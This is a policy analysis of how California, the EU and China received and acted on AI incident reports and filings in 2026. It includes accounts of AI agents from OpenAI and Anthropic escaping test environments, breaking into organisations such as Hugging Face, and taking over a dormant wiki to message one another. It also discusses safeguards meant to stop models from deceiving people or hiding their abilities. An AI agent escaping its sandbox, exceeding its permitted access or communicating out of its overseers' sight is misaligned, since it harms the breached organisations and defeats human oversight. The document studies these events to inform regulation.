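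Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the deception clause. Nobody can tell whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk without detailed information about it, and the purpose of a report is to supply that information. As written, the clause requires the developer to decide these questions before it has to tell the state anything about the event.

### What a Californian report would have added

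If OpenAI had decided that the incident qualified, it would have had to give Cal OES only a few basic facts and a short description. Its public announcement on 21 July already contained much of this. Arnold and Llerena list what policymakers still needed to know at that point: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what it would change before restarting the tests. SB 53 does not require a developer to answer any of these questions.

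METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, answered some of them in August, but only within limits that OpenAI had set. Mission Local reported that the investigators could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings provide good evidence about the agents' behaviour but much less about the company's.

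The state might have learned more from SB 53's confidential summaries of internal use, which can cover unreleased models. OpenAI's first summary after the incident was due around the start of October on the default three-month schedule, though OpenAI could have chosen a different one. It is also uncertain whether a test of hacking ability counts as "internal use". Still, the summary is the only Californian document that could have described the break-in without anyone having to prove deception.

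It is unknown whether the state received such a summary. Mission Local does not say how many incident reports or summaries had reached Cal OES, and the agency does not have to publish a count until its annual digests begin in 2027. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, also called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, the state should not have expected any incident reports at first, but large developers owe summaries even in a year with no incidents to report. Bauer-Kahan chairs the responsible committee, so her uncertainty in August suggests that little of this information had reached legislators.

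By September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. An investigation is a stronger way to get information than a short incident report, because an investigator can ask for records that a developer would never include in one. Mission Local does not give the legal basis for the investigation, but it need not depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or misleads the public about its compliance. KQED notes that Bonta has an agreement with OpenAI, tied to its restructuring as a for-profit company, which may give him another way to get information.

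### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Bonta's office already had a public allegation to consider under that part of the law. In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53's duties began, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

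The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the safety report it published with the model, it said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

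Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy in question, since an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

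OpenAI's concession that its safety rules are ambiguous strengthens the complaint, because the company can hardly blame outsiders for reading them strictly. But a court may hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule with two plausible readings. Because SB 53 leaves companies to write these rules themselves, the law gives them some reason to write vaguely.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office investigated the complaint and dropped it, the public may never know. The office was also poorly equipped to act quickly, because its eight posts for SB 53 were still only a budget proposal in February.

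The episode does show that outsiders can act quickly when documents are public. The Midas Project compared the framework with the safety report, both of which were public, and made its accusation within about a week of the release. It did not need a portal, a form or a state employee. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison with the confidential summaries.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

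The European Commission received at least one report that California did not. On 31 July its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, this presumably means before the company's own announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already described the attack on 16 July. The complaint that Europe met the incident with silence was therefore fair only of the Commission's public statements.

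Anthropic had published its account the day before the officials spoke. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had left environments that were supposed to be isolated connected to the internet. According to Hardwareluxx, the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points and did not need a newly discovered flaw.

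The sources contradict each other on a third incident. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed that OpenAI filed a report but had declined to say when.

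The date matters because Reuters had also found that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company said anything in public. A report sent during those weeks would have given the AI Office a head start, but one sent after the researchers' discovery might have contained little new information.

But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Both accounts seem to come from the same Commission briefing, since each mentions a warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Perhaps Regnier was talking about the Hugging Face report and someone thought he meant the wiki. Until the Commission clarifies this, it is known to have received one incident report from OpenAI and may have received a second.

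The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that a fourth incident produced no formal report. Independent researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company.

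Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report rather narrowly, since it reported what seems to be its most serious incident and apparently left out less serious ones. The law may well permit leaving those out.

### Whether the AI Act required a report

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of four outcomes. The website Agent Liability EU summarises these as death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. The wiki incident fits none of these easily, and The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from it.

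The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case. Hugging Face had to clean up after an intruder, which might count as damage to property if the cost was high enough. If the agents reached personal data, that could also raise a question of fundamental rights. The Code of Practice fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed it. A company that hadn't signed would have a stronger argument for not reporting.

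Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to an unreleased model at all. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, traces the problem to the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties on testing, security and incident reports begin only at release. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released.

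*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports lawyers' view that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of a Euronews report, a Commission official disagrees and believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, but OpenAI could answer that it never intended to test anything in the real world.

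Two legal commentaries give the Commission some support. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be covered by the reporting duty.

The facts of this case help the Commission because OpenAI described only one of the two models that took part in the attack as "pre-release". That was the more capable model, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the research exemption would be a poor defence for its part in the attack. The Act's recital on harm from a model's development also weighs against that defence, though it is not binding. A company whose escaped agents all ran on an unreleased model would have a better argument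 that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office could get around this uncertainty by requesting information, which it can do whether or not an incident is reportable. It sent its first requests in August 2026, but sources disagree about the date. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, and Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed the requests that day. But Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, and Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers, so he was in a position to know. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

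The AI Office therefore used its new powers 22 days after they began, which was 802 days after the Act's adoption.

The requests covered two subjects. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft of a model by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive this request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

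The other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it. The duty to publish a summary had applied to newly released models since August 2025, so the number of companies is a sign of how much was left undone during the year without enforcement powers.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can also demand information through a formal decision. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request will receive another, and it risks a fine for not answering only after that. A reluctant company could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request.

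In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin relayed the report in The Next Web, which had not verified it independently. It is unclear whether these requests were new or the ones sent in August. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, which matches the August letters. She said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

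Hardwareluxx reported that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. As of December there is no public sign of an outcome, which is not surprising after less than four months, given the procedure required before a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the data-backup company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He argued that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

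### Which failures were about time

A faster authority would have helped in some of these cases and made no difference in others.

| Case | What the authority received | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, California | No report known | Scope: the definition left the incident out, on Cal OES's reading |
| Hugging Face, EU | A report, apparently before OpenAI's announcement | Time: no power to demand more until 2 August |
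| Anthropic's three breaches, EU | Notice before publication | Detection: Anthropic found them only by reviewing past tests |
| German wiki, EU | Disputed | Scope: no clear harm; perhaps also late disclosure |
| RubyGems, EU | No formal report | Scope, or OpenAI's reading of it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, California | Public documents with the release | Time and scope: no dedicated staff yet, and a rule in the company's own words |

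The EU's AI Office could not demand documents about the Hugging Face attack until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, and it took another 22 days to send its first requests, a total delay of 34 days. If its powers had started earlier, it would have saved the 12 days and perhaps some of the 22. OpenAI's report seems to have arrived in good time, but its filing date is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the Code's five-day deadline.

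If Euronews is right that the AI Office found the companies' documents insufficient, that is a good sign, because it suggests the office had someone who could see what was missing. The office's requests may also make up for a weakness of incident reports, which are hard to compare when each company describes a different event in its own way. If several developers answer the same questions about how they isolate their tests, officials can see whose protections are weaker before another model escapes.

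Setting up oversight faster in California would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. Even if Cal OES had opened its portal on 1 January and hired twenty engineers, on its own reading of the law OpenAI would still not have had to report anything to it. A broader definition of a reportable incident might have helped much earlier, because OpenAI detected irregular activity in May. If SB 53 had covered near misses, and that activity had counted as one, a report would have been due by 15 June at the latest, more than three weeks before the attack began. Cal OES might still not have acted on it, because the law gives the office no power to question developers and its new posts were not yet funded.

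Prompt officials and a broad definition would not solve the problem of detection, because a deadline that runs from the day of discovery does not press a company to look for incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI connected it with its own test, outside researchers found the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Anthropic discovered its three cases only after another company's failure prompted it to look. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. It also says the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after a report.

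Relying on companies to come forward also distorts what an authority sees. In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed escapes of this kind, and that the others' silence did not mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. An official who judged companies by how many incidents they had disclosed would be hardest on those that had looked most carefully.

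More preparation time will not fix a flawed definition either. New York's RAISE Act gave the state much longer to prepare than California had, but Arnold and Llerena note that the act defines a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's law, as does a similar law in Illinois. If agents escape from a test in the same way after New York's law takes effect, the state's new office will face the same argument about whether the developer had to report the escape.

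## China's filing of AI services before release

China requires providers to file public chatbots before launch, so filing does not depend on whether an event was serious enough to report, the question that caused difficulty in California after the Hugging Face attack. The Chinese system also began working within weeks of the rules' signing, although much of the information it collects differs from what SB 53 or the AI Act requires.

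### From the 2022 registry to the first approvals

China began registering algorithms before it regulated chatbots. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees, took effect on 1 March 2022. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion had to file it within ten working days of launching the service, so the registry recorded algorithms that were already in use. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written under the pseudonym Bit Wise, draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers to explain how the registry developed.

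A second set of rules extended essentially the same filing duty to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. These rules took effect on 10 January 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The CAC published the first batch of filed deep-synthesis algorithms on 23 June 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. That was 164 days after the rules took effect.

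The process was faster for the Interim Measures on generative AI. The CAC released a draft in April 2023, and the final version is dated 10 July. The Measures took effect 36 days later, on 15 August. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot, one of the first services to win approval, opened to the general public on 31 August, so the first approvals came about 52 days after enactment. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, which means the CAC had completed 64 by the end of 2023.

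Those 64 services completed the filing process before China had issued detailed technical requirements. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first set on 29 February 2024 (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*), 234 days after enactment. A full national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025, 845 days after enactment.

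The duty to file before launch came more from the CAC's practice than from the text of the Measures. Article 17 refers companies to the 2022 rules, which allow filing after launch. The CAC built a second, stricter procedure for generative AI alongside the old one, and lawyers began to speak of "dual registration". According to Bit Wise, the older algorithm filing is largely a formality, while under the new procedure officials test the model, often more than once.

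Scholars disagree about whether the filing requirement amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on full filings, while Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration procedure for applications.

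### One filing, step by step

The procedure varies by province, but the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes it for companies in that city. A company first contacts the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the filing form. It then tests its own model and writes up the results in a safety assessment. It must also submit its user agreement, its blocked keywords, its test questions and the rules it gives to the people who label its training data.

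The company must also create test accounts for the officials, some with its content filters on and some with them off. The unfiltered accounts let reviewers see what the model itself produces, including output the filters would block. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable access.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model and resubmits them. Once the service passes, the office sends the file to the national CAC for a second review of the documents and the technology. If the service passes that review too, the CAC issues and publishes a filing number, which the company must display in its product. If it fails, the company has to file again. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations, which Bit Wise could not identify.

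The checks have become specific. The national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2026), lists 31 risks and sets minimum amounts of testing.

| What is checked | Minimum in the national standard |
|---|---|
| A source of training data | Rejected if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful |
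| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images; at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type; at least 98% acceptable |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated every week |
| Questions testing the model's output | 2,000, updated every month; at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 |

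The standard requires a chatbot to answer some questions about China's political system, beliefs and history (last row), so a company cannot satisfy the censors by having its chatbot refuse every political question.

These common minimums make filings easier to compare than the free-form documents that SB 53 allows. However, each company compiles its own test questions, and an easier set will produce a better score. The 90% threshold also suits only some kinds of risk. A chatbot that gives a discriminatory answer to one test question in ten is a nuisance, but one that gives working weapons instructions that often would be dangerous.

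The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because, according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration. CSET's editors doubt how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### How long an applicant waits

The 52 days measure how long the system took to start, and a company applying today should expect to wait longer. Sabio (2026) writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that there is no guaranteed national processing time and that a full filing can take several months, especially if officials test the model repeatedly. Tech Jacks Solutions gives three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration. These are commercial guides, and Sabio's company sells help with filing, so the figures are rough estimates. The CAC's regular notices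 don't include statistics on waiting times.

For comparison, AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* reports that the older algorithm filing takes about 40 working days, including up to 30 for the review.

Apple may have waited much longer. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that the company completed the filing for its Apple Intelligence service on 8 July 2026, under a number that contains the digits 20250616. If those digits record the day Apple applied, the filing took 387 days, but their meaning is unclear. Apple is also not a typical applicant, because it is an American phone maker that planned to build Alibaba's model into its service.

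Sabio attributes many delays to products that don't match their paperwork. For example, an official may log in and find that a safety control the company described is missing. Bit Wise's sources add that an applicant can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, and some companies may repeat this process for a long time. Any average based on completed filings would leave these companies out and understate the wait.

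The CAC completed 377 filings in the six months to October 2026, or about 63 a month. If new applications arrive at about the same rate and the average wait is three to six months, about 190 to 380 applications would be under review at any time. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. That August the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs.

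So China, like California and the EU, had a delay between imposing a duty and having the staff to deal with it. Much of that delay affected applicants, who could not launch while they waited.

### What the count shows

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. These are the latest official totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for June 2026.

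| Date | Filings completed | Registrations completed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not known |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Press reports have sometimes exaggerated the pace. In August 2024, Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs* reported 188 approved models, and a caption put the average at more than one a day for six months. But 64 of those approvals dated from 2023, so the 2024 rate was closer to one every two days.

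The growth is good evidence that the offices can process far more filings than they could in 2024. It does not necessarily mean that each review has become faster, because part of the recent increase probably comes from companies that should have filed earlier. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI applications, with unfiled and unregistered services among its first targets. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, though not all for missing filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that companies completed 49 registrations in March and April. They completed 224 in September and October.

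The totals count services, which makes them a poor guide to the size of the industry. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that they are not the number of models developed or companies operating. One company may file several services, and models that never reach the public don't appear. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of which had completed a filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a launch.

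It's even harder to judge from the totals how closely officials check services. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or see what changes officials required. If the number of filings doubles, the agency may have hired more reviewers, bought better testing software or started checking less.

The standard's three sets of questions contain at least 3,000 in total. If officials put every question to each successful applicant once, 63 filings a month would produce roughly 189,000 answers to mark, before any retests. Software can mark most of these answers when the aim is to find forbidden content. The work is concentrated in a few places. Beijing alone accounted for over 200 filings, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

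According to the November notice, the CAC recorded a change to the details of just one of more than 1,100 existing filings in September and October. Companies surely updated far more than one model in that time. The standard tells providers to reassess a model themselves after an important update, so most updates probably never appear in the published record. Officials may still hear about them, since Bit Wise describes continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch.

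A filing also does not guarantee that the controls work. Early in the scheme, The Decoder reported that an experiment had still got Chinese models to discuss politically sensitive topics, which the reviews are meant to prevent.

### Why China could start quickly

The CAC had offices in every province and had regulated online content for years, so it could accept its first filing without creating a new department. The EU had to create the AI Office first. Large technology companies had also been filing algorithms in an existing Chinese registry since 2022, so they and the authorities already knew the basic documents and which services the authorities regarded as able to influence public opinion.

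The CAC and six other agencies issued the Measures without a legislative vote, three months after publishing the draft. China's duties began to apply about eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 32 months in the EU and 37 in California.

The power to delay a launch probably mattered most. It lets an authority start with a handful of applicants and improvise while the rest wait. An authority that receives incident reports, by contrast, has to be ready when the first one arrives, because the harm may be continuing.

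Private companies help enforce that power. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services in China, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator cited the deep-synthesis rules and told developers that they lacked the necessary permits. The duty to display a filing number has a similar effect, since rivals and customers need no technical knowledge to see that the number is missing.

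Finally, the CAC started with incomplete rules and refined them as companies used them. This avoided the months that the EU spent on its Code and guidelines, but it made the system unpredictable. Bit Wise's sources said that one company's experience could differ from another's, and from its own three months earlier. They also disagreed about basic points, such as whether a company begins the full procedure itself or waits for the CAC to request it. A European company could have challenged such treatment more easily, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the 52 days as a target for other governments.

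### What the filings leave out

The speed is less impressive because the Chinese filings don't cover the same risks as the Western reports. The national standard divides its 31 risks into five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

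None of the 31 items on the standard's list mentions autonomous hacking, a model escaping its developer's control, or help with biological weapons. A reviewer might still reject a chatbot that gives instructions for making a nerve agent, because the list includes promotion of terrorism and anything else prohibited by law. But the standard doesn't require the company to find out how capable its model is in these areas.

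CSET, introducing an earlier draft of the standard in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, judged that it mainly aimed to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes control of information as the government's top priority, with lighter duties before release for other risks. These descriptions are a little unfair to the final standard, which also has companies look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their code for security flaws and keep the systems that train a model apart from those that run it. These checks are useful against hackers and saboteurs, but would reveal less about a model that pursues a task in ways its developer did not intend.

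Internal models are a larger, deliberate gap. After receiving comments on the draft, the CAC explicitly excluded research and uses not offered to the public. *平衡与发展* (2023), another analysis by the law firm Han Kun, welcomed the exclusion as a great relief for developers while they build a model and as reassurance for companies that wanted to use AI for their own work.

OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A Chinese laboratory testing such a model would not have had to file anything with the CAC, whereas SB 53's internal-use summaries can at least cover unreleased models.

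A filing might not have helped much even if the model had been public. The standard's question banks test how a service responds to prompts. OpenAI's agents worked for days, used tools and exchanged messages with each other. A reviewer asking 3,000 questions through a chat account would be unlikely to observe this behavior.

### Incident reports, ethics reviews and rules on agents

China has other rules that cover some of these gaps, many of them added since 2025. The strongest are the cybersecurity incident measures the CAC issued in September 2025. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains that most network operators must report incidents in the top three grades to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of learning of them. SB 53 allows 15 days, and the EU's Code allows two to 15 days depending on the harm.

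The four-hour rule applies whether or not the AI model is public. If a laboratory's agents broke into another Chinese company's systems, the victim might have to report the intrusion even if the laboratory said nothing. That would help in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim noticed the attack first. However, the intrusion would have to reach the required grade of severity, and the victim might not know that an AI agent was responsible. An escape that damaged nobody's network could go unreported.

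TC260 published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in the same month. It tells providers to report serious incidents immediately if they occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or may have harmful social effects. Mondaq's examples of serious incidents are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks, so the guide again mainly covers content and data.

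Ethics reviews cover an earlier stage of AI development than filing does. China already had general rules for reviewing the ethics of scientific research, and a draft published in August 2025 set out more detailed ones for AI. The draft would have required outside experts to conduct a second review of research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, among other subjects. China's industry ministry and ten other departments issued trial measures for AI ethics reviews on 3 April 2026, and DLA Piper lists controllability among the main points that reviewers have to consider. The measures are the clearest sign that Chinese oversight extends to models before anyone offers them to the public. But reviewers assess a research plan before the researchers know how the model will behave, so their review is less useful than a report on what the model did.

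Chinese guidance on AI agents comes closest to addressing the failures of 2026. In July, TC260 advised organisations that use agents to choose ones with sandboxes (sealed environments) and activity logs, give them as little access as possible and require confirmation for high-risk operations. A separate draft from April lists the weakening of human control as one of five main categories of AI risk. Both documents show that officials were considering more than forbidden speech. However, both are guidance, and DLA Piper describes no duty in them to tell the government when an agent escapes.

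China now has rules or guidance on most of the risks that worry Western regulators, not only on what chatbots say. But its strongest check, a review by two levels of government before launch, applies to the content of public services. For internal models and loss of control, China relies on cybersecurity reports and on ethics reviews whose AI-specific rules date only from April 2026. There is little public evidence of what officials have learned from either about the most advanced models.

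That division may change. In its legislative plan for 2026, issued on 12 May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation on AI. The plan gives no timetable, and such a law, unlike the Interim Measures, would have to pass through the legislature.

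## Whether the delays fit short AI timelines

China approved its first chatbots about 52 days after issuing the Interim Measures. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information 802 days after the EU adopted the AI Act. Whether either delay is short enough depends partly on how soon the most consequential AI systems arrive. The table counts each delay in days from enactment.

| Milestone | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
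|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | 13 June 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 10 July 2023 |
| Application date | 415 | 94 | 36 |
| Guidance published | 392 (Code), 400 (guidelines) | None known | 234 (first technical requirements) |
| Intake channel open | 509 (incident form) | 122 to 224 (portal) | 52 at most |
| Competent staff in post | Partly reached: about 70 people after about 775 | Not confirmed; 275 at the earliest for new posts | Existing offices |
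| Enforcement date | 780 | 94 | 36 |
| First report received | 778 at most (incident report) | Not confirmed | 52 at most |
| First report acted on | 802 (first formal requests) | Not confirmed | About 52 (first approvals) |

By 1 December 2026, 428 days had passed since Newsom signed SB 53, so any milestone California hadn't reached by then will take longer than that. China's figures cover only the review of public chatbots.

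### What forecasters expect

People with "short timelines" believe that AI able to transform the economy or automate AI research will probably arrive within a few years. The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) predicted when an "automated coder" would exist. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) added dates for a "superhuman AI researcher" and for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Both updates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

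OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target for an AI researcher, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives early 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of volunteers. The slowest forecast comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

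| Event | What it means | When |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
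| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's AI researcher | A model that can make further progress on deep learning and on keeping AI aligned with human aims | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus' AGI | One system passes several tests, including a long conversation with a judge and the assembly of a model car | 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033; median of October 2032 by late July 2026 |
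| The expert panel's AGI | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

These dates conflict less than they seem, because an AI could take over programming at one company long before it could replace lawyers and accountants. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so any AI that met the panel's definition of AGI could also automate it. Automated AI research should therefore arrive no later than the panel's AGI, and perhaps years earlier.

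### How far AI moves during a delay

The usual measure of AI progress over time is METR's "time horizon". As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software work. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a human expert 12 hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

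METR's original chart showed the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The EU's enforcement powers began 731 days, or 24 months, after the AI Act entered into force. At that rate, task length would double six times in 24 months, a 64-fold increase. At the slower rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would double about 3.4 times, an 11-fold increase. Over SB 53's 94 days, task length would grow 1.7-fold at the faster rate and 1.4-fold at the slower one.

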